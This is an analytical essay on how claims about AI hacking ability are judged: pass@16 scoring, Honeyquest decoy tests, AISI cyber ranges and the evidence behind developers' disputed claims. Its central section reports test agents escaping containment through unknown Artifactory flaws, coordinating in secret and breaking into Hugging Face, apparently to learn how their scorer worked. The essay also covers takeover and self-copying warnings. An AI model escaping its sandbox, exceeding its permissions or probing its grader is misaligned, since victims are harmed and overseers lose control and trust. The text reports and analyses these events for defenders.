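AISI published the share of runs that each model finished. OpenAI scores its own ranges more generously with pass@16, which counts a range as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in 20% of attempts has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁶) of passing. If AISI had counted any success in ten runs as a pass, GPT-5.5 and both versions of Mythos Preview would have had perfect scores on The Last Ones.

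Anthropic has also allowed many attempts. *Cybersecurity AI*, a paper on CAI's contest results by the team that built it, complains that some challenges in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card took up to 30 tries and that Anthropic didn't disclose the scaffold, the number of tokens or the cost. The team has a cheaper model of its own to promote, but the complaint is fair because an attacker who succeeds on the thirtieth try has paid for all thirty runs.

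Pass@16 is a suitable measure for attackers who can fail without being noticed. It also suits a criminal who attacks 16 similar companies and needs to get into only one, since an alarm at one company won't necessarily warn the others.

It is misleading when the attacker wants one particular company and someone there is watching. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failed attempt gets the attacker thrown out for good with probability *q*. The chance of failing and still being able to try again is *r* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The chance of succeeding within 16 attempts is then *p*(1 − *r*¹⁶) / (1 − *r*). For a model that succeeds 20% of the time, this gives:

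| Chance that a failure gets the attacker thrown out | Chance of success within 16 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 20% |

A defender who catches one in four failed attempts roughly halves the attacker's chances. Most public cyber ranges fall on the top line of this table, because a failed attempt there only uses up tokens.

Readers also can't calculate the chance of success on one attempt from a pass@16 score. A model that succeeds 20% of the time on every scenario would pass nearly all of them, while a model that succeeds 40% of the time on half the scenarios and never on the others would pass only about half, even though both average 20%. Large improvements also barely change a score that is already high. If the chance per attempt doubles from 20% to 40%, pass@16 rises from 97% to just under 100%.

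### Horizon3's decoys

Alarms matter even more if AI attackers are unusually likely to set them off. Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3, made this argument to Kantrowitz in the newsletter Big Technology. He said that models do well on cyber ranges but are "not good at all in networks that are actively fighting back". His evidence was an experiment with decoys, such as fake passwords that set off an alert when somebody tries to use them. According to Antani, AI fell for the decoys 92% of the time, compared with 37% for expert human hackers.

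Only the four worst performers took the bait 92% of the time: Kimi K2.5 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Horizon3's white paper *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), which summarises a study by its researchers Prinos, Brush and Denton, gives an average of 78.5% for 21 models. The best model still took the bait 61% of the time, so the difference from people is large even without exaggerating the average.

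The experiment was also much further from a real attack than Antani made it sound. Prinos and colleagues used Honeyquest, a test that other researchers had built for people. They showed each model 174 fake snapshots of a system, such as a list of files or a web server's log, and asked which lines it would attack and which looked like traps. The human figure came from 47 professional attackers in the earlier study. As the security blogger hrbrmstr pointed out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (2026), the models answered each question in a single turn, without tools or memory. They weren't moving through a network, and choosing a trap had no consequences.

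The AI models may simply have marked more lines than people did. They also identified real vulnerabilities 77.6% of the time, compared with 44% for people. They might have been more careful if each mistake had ended the attack.

Oddly, recognising traps seemed to do little to help models avoid them in this test. When a model's reasoning labelled something a trap, the model attacked it anyway 73% of the time. Suspicion appeared in Opus 4.8's reasoning in 98% of cases, and it took the bait in 73%. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 10% and 68%.

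Another experiment had a conflicting result. hrbrmstr notes that the success rate of AI attackers, including Opus 4.7, fell sharply when the security company Tracebit told them there might be decoys. Nobody has yet explained the difference between the two results. Live agents do fall for some decoys, though. Those that Liu and colleagues tested also set off honeypots.

Horizon3 has a commercial interest in this subject. It sells an automated attacker that companies use to test their own networks, its white paper advises companies to test their decoys against AI, and it sponsored the interview with Antani. But OpenAI gave similar advice at the Black Hat security conference, after its own test agents had reached real systems that summer. It recommended decoys because doubt about whether a password is real slows an attacker down, according to Tracebit, which has its own stake in the advice because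 it sells decoys.

If the rates from Honeyquest held on a real network, three decoys in an attacker's path would catch an average model 99% of the time (1 − 0.215³) and a human expert 75% of the time. This assumes that somebody responds to the alert and that each decoy is an independent test, which is unlikely once a model has detected that there are traps around it. In the study, decoys distracted people from real weaknesses but did not clearly distract the models, which went after both. A company that ignores its alerts would therefore gain little from using decoys against AI.

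### Attack and defence in the same contest

Francesco Balassone and colleagues ran a more controlled test of AI agents against live opposition. *Cybersecurity AI*, their 2025 paper on attack-and-defence contests, describes 23 matches on the training site Hack The Box. Each of the two teams had an identical vulnerable machine, one agent to protect it and another to attack the opponent's. Matches lasted 15 minutes, and teams lost points if their defence stopped the machine's normal services from working. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025.

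| Result for the 46 teams | Share |
|---|---|
| Attacker broke into the opponent's machine | 28.3% |
| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender fixed a flaw and kept all services running | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and kept the attacker out | 15.2% |

Defence looks almost twice as successful as attack if fixing one flaw is enough, but the advantage disappears if the machine must also keep working, as any real company would require. Attackers succeeded slightly more often than defenders who had to fix a flaw while keeping all services running, and nearly twice as often as defenders on the strictest measure. With only 46 teams, both differences could be due to chance. Balassone and colleagues conclude that there was no significant difference, which doesn't show that attack and defence were equally successful.

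The agents were fairly poor at both attacking and defending. Twelve of the matches ended in a draw, and only one team gained full control of its opponent's machine. Since the contest used a single older model, it can't show how a newer attacker would fare against a newer defender. It also had no undefended machines for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the defenders reduced the attackers' success. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* is better suited to measuring this because it tests the same attacker with and without AI defenders.

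Two of the seven authors, including Balassone, work for Alias Robotics, which builds CAI, and the paper urges defenders to adopt such tools. But the authors reported the stricter measures as well as the easy one, which made the result less favorable to AI defenders than it could have been.

### High scores and weak networks

AISI's figures show a gap between CTF scores and performance on longer attacks. In April, Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level CTF tasks but finished only 30% of its runs on The Last Ones. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI in OT*, cite a similar pattern for AI agents on a large collection of tests, with about 70% success on knowledge questions and 20–40% on multi-step attacks against an opponent.

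The contest result from CAI's own builders needs similar caution. CAI briefly led more than 1,000 teams in an industrial security competition in October 2025 and finished sixth, even though its builders stopped it halfway through. But people fetched the challenges, submitted its answers and gave it occasional hints, and nobody in the contest was trying to catch it.

Practitioners are often right to dismiss CTFs as too easy, but that doesn't mean models have stopped improving. David Slater, who co-founded the security company Armadin, told Axios that his agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling the benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". Once models solve nearly everything, a better model can't get a noticeably better score. In May, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks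 in AISI's set of narrower tests on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, so AISI could no longer tell how much harder a task the model could manage.

The complaint about missing defenders also matters less for organizations that don't have any. An attacker who can choose among thousands of companies doesn't need to beat the best-protected one. Antani made a similar point while arguing that people exaggerate the danger of AI. "The attacker didn't need Mythos to hack you," he said. He also claimed that half of the flaws on the US government's list of those attackers are already exploiting remain unfixed two months after the warning. He accepted that AI helps attackers exploit such flaws faster.

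### Tests with the defences switched on

By the summer of 2026, several organizations were trying to make the tests harder. In June, Irregular, the firm behind CyScenarioBench, published the design of FrontierCyber, which uses real phones, databases and networks with their normal protections and without planted flaws or hints. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) describes how it gives credit for partial success. For example, Irregular might put an app with a unique name on a phone that the model is attacking through the browser. A browser shouldn't be able to see which apps are installed, so if the name turns up in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past one of the phone's protections. The drawback is that nobody knows beforehand how hard a real target is, or whether it has a flaw that anyone could find.

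In September the consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on a defended network that used Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts and permissions. It judged the attacks by the network's logs, so a model couldn't score just by claiming success. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that only Mythos could break in and take control without a stolen password, and that three other models could do so with one.

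The models worked without supporting software in the main ranking. Booz Allen then gave Claude Sonnet 5, which had come 15th, a better scaffold, and it did about as well as Mythos, so the ranking probably understated what most of the models could do for a real attacker. The test didn't settle how they would cope with defenders. Booz Allen used intrusion sensors to score the attacks, but The Next Web doesn't mention anyone responding to the attacks. The firm was launching a product for disrupting AI attacks at the same time.

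Over two weeks, AISI staff also had several models search a test copy of AISI's own defended cloud platform for incorrect settings. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This was useful evidence from a real system, but the models were helping the defenders.

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The range simulates a company with three separate groups of accounts and machines, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software on each machine that blocks suspicious activity. AISI did not plant a route through the network. The model has to recover a scrambled copy of the password for the research department's main administrator account.

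Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra finished 11 of 11, excluding one that an infrastructure fault cut short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never finished. This difference is too large to be luck, unlike the differences in scores on The Last Ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 74% on this range.

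AISI had made the range easier than it intended, however. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a mistake in the router's settings let the models pretend to be connecting from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work properly in the simulation, and OpenAI's safeguards were off. The network had no cloud services, which most companies now rely on.

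AISI had said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, but Zero Energy also had no security team, and no human or AI was responding to alerts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6. The models spent much of that time experimenting on the company's systems, which would have given a security team many chances to notice them.

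The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the result was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI plans to fix the router and test models from both outside and inside the network, to measure separately how well they break in and what they do afterwards.

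## The test escapes and the "Critical" rating of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The agents were working on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Hugging Face was a real company with staff who respond to attacks, so sceptics' long-standing objection that success in a test proved little about real networks applied less to this break-in.

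Other developers had similar incidents. In the CyberScoop article *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) wrote that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others had hacked their way onto the open internet in the preceding few months. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The Hugging Face case is a good test of the sceptics' position because the victim, the developer and outside investigators all published accounts of it.

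### What the agents did

The agents could install software only through Artifactory, JFrog's package store. OpenAI wrote in its 26 August technical report that the agents began exploiting an unknown flaw in Artifactory on 8 July to reach the internet. They found Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed online and combined them with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of the company's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines. They went from one server to high-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

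*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's summary of its investigation. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions over four and a half days, or between two and three a minute. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym and CyberGym, a similar benchmark.

The scale was unusual too. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it intended to keep apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

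Many of these agents were working on tasks that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found 198 such tasks among ExploitGym's 898, and they made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Hugging Face thought the agents had broken in to steal the solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to generate the strings they needed to submit, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check.

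### Who confirmed the account?

No victim came forward when Anthropic reported the GTG-1002 espionage campaign in November 2025, but in July 2026 the victim published first. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July and described an attack that an autonomous AI system had carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face didn't know whose system it was, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

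| Claim | Evidence from outside OpenAI |
|---|---|
| An AI system broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's own records, before OpenAI came forward |
| The system was OpenAI's | Hugging Face's investigation and the agents' records, which Wijk and colleagues read |
| The agents escaped through unknown flaws in Artifactory | JFrog, which fixed eight flaws and credited them to OpenAI |
| They used a machine rented from the cloud company Modal | Modal's technology chief |
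| About 700 agents took part | Wijk and colleagues, using data from OpenAI |
| OpenAI's normal safeguards would have caught the attack | None from Wijk and colleagues, who did not examine this |

Willison (2026) found the eight flaws in JFrog's release notes. In a separate post, Willison quoted the Modal executive, who confirmed the agents had used a customer's unprotected service but said they had not compromised Modal's platform. OpenAI also worked with the security company CrowdStrike to validate its account, but CrowdStrike advised OpenAI on its own investigation.

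Wijk and colleagues were more independent, with some limits. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI chose the period they could investigate, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from their report. They stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they marked. They had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they described as "often unreliable", to read the enormous transcripts. They also admitted that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in had affected some of their decisions about the text.

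The victim and the developer also corrected their own accounts. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists several of these corrections, including one in which Hugging Face replaced a strong claim about answer keys with a more careful one. The basic facts of the break-in did not change, and they are much better established than those of any earlier case in which a developer claimed that AI had run an attack.

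### Did a defended network hold?

Heelan had cautioned in January that his exploit tests were much weaker evidence of whether agents could move between machines, keep access and steal data. The agents did all three at Hugging Face. The claim that AI agents can't carry out a long attack on a real system is no longer reasonable. Hugging Face wrote that autonomous AI attacks were "no longer theoretical".

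The agents had advantages that most attackers lacked. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and let some agents work far longer than its products allow. An unreleased research model, trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use, played a smaller part. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server, but Hugging Face's permissions stopped it from reaching secrets elsewhere in the cluster. However, the research model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, so other companies may not need much larger models to get similar results.

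The defenders' performance is harder to judge. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to sort alerts, detected the intrusion, and its staff removed the attackers, but by then the agents had administrator-level access. The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach someone within minutes on any day, which suggests the response had been slower than the company wanted.

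The defenders may not have ended the attack by themselves. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, and they didn't know why. Some of the agents may have run out of time. If they hadn't, Hugging Face might have had to fight the attack for longer.

OpenAI wrote that the incident showed agents could attack "hardened production environments". That description suits OpenAI, because a break-in through strong defences is less embarrassing than one through weak ones. The commentary *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems* blamed OpenAI for its poor protections and Hugging Face for a vulnerable production database. The attack started with exposed credentials and a data service that could be made to run an outsider's code. One break-in can't show whether a bank with stricter controls would have stopped the attack much earlier.

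### An ordinary security failure?

Many practitioners thought the attack was real but saw familiar mistakes in it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argued that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, "not the moves it makes". It recommended the old remedies of giving each account as little access as possible, making credentials expire quickly, and watching what automated accounts do.

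OpenAI's own timeline supports this reading. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble:

- In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to ExploitGym. The people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
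- On 5 July, after Artifactory had crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests with new restrictions in place. The agents got out through a different flaw the next day.

A company that found a human intruder with administrator access to its systems would probably not let that person back in two days later. Someone who had the authority to stop the test and knew why it mattered could have acted on the first three warnings without any new science.

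The last one is more of a problem for the practitioners' argument. OpenAI had found and blocked the hole, but the agents found another almost immediately. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warned that better security controls alone wouldn't prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable. They are right about any defence that depends on a program having no undiscovered flaws, because OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to find such flaws.

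But established security practice covers that too, by leaving no route to the outside. After the attack, OpenAI initially blocked all outgoing connections from the test machines and later removed Artifactory from that environment. Such isolation makes the agents less useful, since many tasks need software or information from the internet. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, accepted in Johnson's article that controls reduce capability and speed to some extent, and called this a familiar problem in cybersecurity. His argument holds up well as advice to developers, but security practice can't settle whether they will accept these losses when a competitor might not.

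### Warnings of a takeover

Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who runs threat intelligence at the security company SentinelOne, took the incidents seriously but objected to people using cybersecurity "as an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". He told Johnson that some people moved from AI hacking everything to AI controlling everything to AI killing everyone, without justifying the steps.

Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, told CBS News that people couldn't unplug a leading model once it was in use, because it would copy itself to thousands of computers. Matt Tait, who used to work for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replied that the most capable models need machines that "are functionally supercomputers" and are found almost only in data centres. He saw "zero chance" of Anthropic's best models escaping this way.

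Tait's point about hardware is a strong reply to Coxon, but it doesn't apply to what happened in July. The model ran on OpenAI's computers while the agents sent commands to other people's, so the agents didn't need to copy it anywhere. OpenAI could therefore stop the model, and had shut it down completely by 25 July. If a hostile government had been running it, nobody else could have switched it off so easily. Tait's argument also covers only the most capable models. Hugging Face used its own machines to analyse the attack with GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download.

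Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one at Hugging Face could build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, capable of "taking over the entire internet". Ciaran Martin, the former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because it didn't explain how the attack would work, how the botnet would survive or how it would escape the police.

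The July attack partly answers the first of these questions, since the agents found flaws, shared them and controlled servers remotely through public websites. It provides almost no evidence on the other two. The agents controlled one company's machines for days before losing them. Amodei could still be right about what later models will do, but he would need to explain the missing steps, as would anyone predicting a human attack of that size.

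Others were less calm than the people Johnson interviewed. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies' claims, treated the attack as real in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* and wanted the industry to slow down or pause. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last one. People who accept every fact in the case can still disagree about how alarming it is, because the argument is largely about future models.

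### The Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra

The next dispute was about OpenAI's rating of its forthcoming model, Astra. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking ability in the model. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, making Astra the first model OpenAI had put at that level. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

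A model can reach the "High" level by writing working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. OpenAI defines two ways to reach the higher "Critical" level, and the first requires the model to do this in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help.

As evidence, *Path to Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a private test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far less text, and it found and used two zero-days in the process. The paper also reports that in separate expert-led tests, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a file, and combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user full control.

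These are serious results. The browser attack included an escape from the sandbox, the layer of defence missing from Anthropic's Firefox test in April. But the results don't match the definition very closely. OpenAI described one browser, one operating system and a set of flaws from a single program, which falls short of "many" critical systems. It didn't name the browser, the operating system or the experts, or say how many attempts failed. It also didn't explain how much the experts did, which matters because the definition requires a model to work without human help.

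The rating makes more sense as a precaution than as a measurement. Browsers are among the most carefully tested programs, so a model that can break one can probably break many less protected systems. A company that waited for proof across dozens of them would be acting very late. In 2025 practitioners had reason to worry that OpenAI's tests understated what GPT-5 could do in a good scaffold, but if OpenAI erred with this rating, it overstated the model's ability.

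Outsiders could check little of this in September. OpenAI was reporting the two zero-days to the software's maintainers, who could confirm that the flaws existed but not that Astra had found them unaided. It promised more detail in the system card. Repeating the tests would have required access to Astra's full hacking abilities, which OpenAI first gave to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards on the general version might also block legitimate work. Hugging Face had run into this problem in July, when the commercial models it initially tried refused to analyse the attacker's commands.

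The best outside support for OpenAI's claim that Astra can attack protected systems by itself came in December, when Astra succeeded on AISI's hardest range, though nobody was defending it. The result doesn't show that OpenAI set the threshold for Critical correctly.

OpenAI also claimed that Astra was better behaved. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Without the normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had just spent weeks training Astra to respect such limits, and good behaviour in a test modelled on a famous incident may not carry over to situations nobody has anticipated.

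### Were the warnings advertising?

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Hindustan Times in July (*‘Primarily a PR story’*) that the Hugging Face story was "primarily a public-relations story promoted by OpenAI". He compared it to OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back its model GPT-2 as too dangerous. He argued that by calling its technology dangerous, OpenAI was telling investors that the technology was powerful. He also said that language models were getting "quite good" at finding security flaws, so his complaint was mostly about the presentation. The security blog flyingpenguin was harsher. Its post *The Disgusting OpenAI Angel Food Cake of Black Hat* compared OpenAI to the showman P.T. Barnum and called the harm foreseeable.

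OpenAI described the attack on Hugging Face in flattering terms, as an "unprecedented cyber incident" involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". But a publicity campaign doesn't usually begin with the victim reporting a crime to the police, as Hugging Face did before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI's later report also revealed that its staff had let the test continue after an alert. The incident raised the question of prosecution, which few companies would invite for the sake of publicity. Schneier, who had called the Mythos launch a PR play in April, asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the US law against computer hacking. A reader replied that prosecutors would struggle to prove intent.

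The charge is harder to dismiss for the Critical rating. OpenAI did delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. But in announcing the rating, it also told customers that they would soon be able to buy its most capable hacking model to date, and nearly all the evidence at the time came from OpenAI itself.

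## What the disputes share, and how the two communities judge evidence

Neither the developers nor their critics consistently won these disputes. In the table below, a side is "closer" if its position was closer to what later or outside evidence showed, whether or not it had good reasons at the time.

| Claim | Evidence published at first | Main objection | What other evidence showed | Who came closer |
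|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus found a subtle Linux flaw (March 2024) | A shared chat | It had described something that wasn't a bug | Heelan's reruns failed too | The critics |
| GPT-5's hacking ability was below "High" (August 2025) | Test scores and an outside firm's findings | It did much better in XBOW's scaffold | Strong contest results, but nobody repeated XBOW's comparison | Neither |
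| AI did 80–90% of GTG-1002's tactical work (November 2025) | A report without indicators, logs or a formula | Nobody could check it | No outside confirmation of the figure | Neither |
| Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws (April 2026) | 198 checked reports, a few bugs, some hashes | Too little evidence for such a large claim | Reviewers had confirmed over a thousand by late May | The developer, though its "thousands" was a projection |
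| Mythos Preview was a leap beyond earlier tools (tested on curl, May 2026) | One real vulnerability out of five reported | The hype was mostly marketing | Others soon found many more flaws in curl, but exploit tests showed a real advance | Neither |
| A model can complete a simulated network attack (April 2026) | Completion rates over ten runs | Nobody was defending the network | Newer models finished a harder range, also undefended | AISI, which had claimed no more than that |
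| AI agents broke into Hugging Face (July 2026) | Accounts by the victim and the developer | Ordinary security failures allowed it | Outside investigators confirmed the break-in | Both |
| GPT-6 Astra reached "Critical" (September 2026) | OpenAI's account of its own tests | Outsiders could check very little | Astra finished AISI's hardest range | The developer on ability, neither on the threshold |
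| Spies and criminals used AI throughout their attacks (September 2026) | Indicators and names of malware | No baseline, and hand-picked cases | Microsoft's account matched part of one operation | The developer on the attacks, neither on AI's share |

The critics won outright only on the oldest and smallest claim. Several other disputes ended in split results because the claim and the objection were about different things. For example, Anthropic's statement that AI had done most of GTG-1002's work can be true even if critics are right that they couldn't check it.

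### Which objections held up

The critics' complaints about missing detail have proved the most justified. Anthropic withheld indicators of compromise in November 2025 but published them in September 2026, so it could evidently provide what the critics had asked for. No developer has yet answered the complaint about baselines by showing what the same attackers would have achieved without AI. Critics were also right to distrust selected examples, since reviewers agreed with Mythos Preview's severity ratings much less often in later reviews than in the first sample Anthropic described.

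Readers could have caught some of the exaggeration just by comparing Anthropic's announcements about GTG-1002 and Mythos Preview with its technical documents on both, which were more modest.

The objection that models can't do the work has held up worst. Fourteen months after Clinton's mistaken claim about Claude 3 Opus, Heelan, who had refuted it, described finding a real kernel flaw with o3. In November 2025 practitioners doubted that agents could run most of an intrusion, and eight months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Neither later event makes the earlier claim true. But a judgement about what models can do may be out of date when the next model appears, while the objection that a 2025 report lacked a baseline still holds.

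The AI policy writer Philip Fox argued in *5 Takes on Mythos* that if people dismiss an ability as old because another model had it four months earlier, that itself shows how fast models are improving.

There is also a logical reason why this objection did so badly. Cormac Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, a paper he wrote at Microsoft Research, showed that evidence can refute some statements about security but not others. His argument runs as follows:

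1. Call a system secure if no attacker will ever break into it.
2. A single break-in proves that a system is not secure.
3. Nothing anyone observes can prove that a system is secure, because the break-in may come tomorrow.
4. Suppose an expert says that a certain precaution is necessary for security. To refute this, someone would have to find a secure system without the precaution, and step 3 makes that impossible.

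Herley had used a six-letter, lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but even that doesn't refute the advice to use a longer one. He concluded that new evidence can add precautions to the list but never remove any.

The same reasoning applies to predictions. Herley pointed out that nobody can refute a claim that something will happen unless it comes with a time limit. A single model can disprove the claim that no model can do a task, but nothing can disprove an undated claim that models will cause a catastrophe. Sceptics who made claims about ability therefore risked being proved wrong in a way that many of the people issuing warnings did not. As a result, a list of predictions that aged badly will overrepresent the sceptics' mistakes, though this doesn't make the warnings false.

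Amodei's botnet warning did have a time limit of 6 to 12 months from September 2026. But he was describing what a swarm of agents could do, so if nothing has happened by September 2027, he can still say that the ability exists and nobody has used it.

### Where the idea of epistemic cultures comes from

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina developed the idea of epistemic cultures by comparing a molecular biology laboratory with one in high-energy physics. She defined them as "cultures that create and warrant knowledge" (quoted in Kruse and Silvast, *Alignment Work and Epistemic Cultures*). She was more interested in a field's "machineries", meaning the instruments, methods and ways of working that produce its findings, than in the findings themselves. Researchers in fields with different machineries come to know different things, even when they study the same object.

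Security practitioners can draw on maintainers who try to reproduce a bug, the public list of CVEs, and companies that search their records for an attacker's addresses. People who assess AI risk rely more on benchmarks, repeated runs of a model, trend lines and risk thresholds. A maintainer may learn a great deal about five bugs but nothing about next year's models, and an evaluator may plot a convincing trend without ever seeing a company lose its data.

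Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied AI safety as a culture of this kind in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They looked at how this happens in web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly describes researchers who built their own intellectual world outside universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths in doing so.

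Ahmed and colleagues help explain why forecasts are so important in these arguments. But they set out to describe one community without comparing it to others, and they didn't study the security teams at AI developers. Jacob Klein, who investigates attackers for Anthropic, may have more in common with a threat analyst at Microsoft than with someone who writes forecasts on a web forum.

### How scientific is security?

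Practitioners' skepticism does not necessarily make them rigorous empiricists. *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, by the security researchers Herley and van Oorschot, found that their field made surprisingly little use of practices standard in other sciences, such as testing theories against observation.

Their best example is the rule that passwords should contain capitals, digits and special characters. Experts first recommended this decades ago, hoping users would choose nearly random passwords. They also recommended storing passwords in scrambled form, which made it hard to check what users were choosing. By the time researchers measured the effect and found that the rule wasn't working as expected, a US government standard had helped to spread it widely.

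Herley and van Oorschot also describe a disagreement about papers that demonstrate attacks. Some researchers think a new kind of attack can overturn what everyone believed about defence. Others think journals and conferences publish too many of these papers, and one warned against calling the hunt for vulnerabilities "research". So a working exploit doesn't impress everyone in security, even though hackers tend to find it more convincing than any other evidence.

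Herley and van Oorschot reject the common defence that security is special because its opponents adapt, since biologists and military planners face adaptive opponents too. Their point also applies to cyber ranges. The lack of defenders is a good reason to distrust a high score on The Last Ones, but researchers can fix it by testing models against defenders who respond.

Practitioners have also seen inflated threats before, and some came from their own industry. In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, Brito and Watkins (2011) compared Washington's warnings about "cyber doom" with the case for invading Iraq. They used a political science definition of threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. A think-tank commission had warned that outsiders probed the US Defense Department's computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins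 answered that probing a network is like trying a doorknob to see if it's locked, and that the number of attempts doesn't show that anyone got in.

They also described how a claim can seem better supported as people repeat it. Before the Iraq war, anonymous officials told The New York Times that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for a nuclear programme. Vice-President Dick Cheney then cited the newspaper's story on television.

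Something similar happened with GTG-1002, though nothing suggests that anyone planned it. MITRE's entry on the campaign relied on Anthropic's report. Jackson and colleagues, who work at a cybersecurity research centre in Berkeley, opened their January 2026 paper by stating as fact that AI "autonomously executed 80-90% of tactical operations". They also criticised developers' risk thresholds as "weakly connected to empirical evidence". A reader who saw the figure in several places might have thought several people had checked it.

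In 2011, Princeton CITP's *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either* disputed the charge of threat inflation. It called the subject worthy of debate but argued that Brito and Watkins had reached the wrong conclusions.

### Does a quiet month count as evidence?

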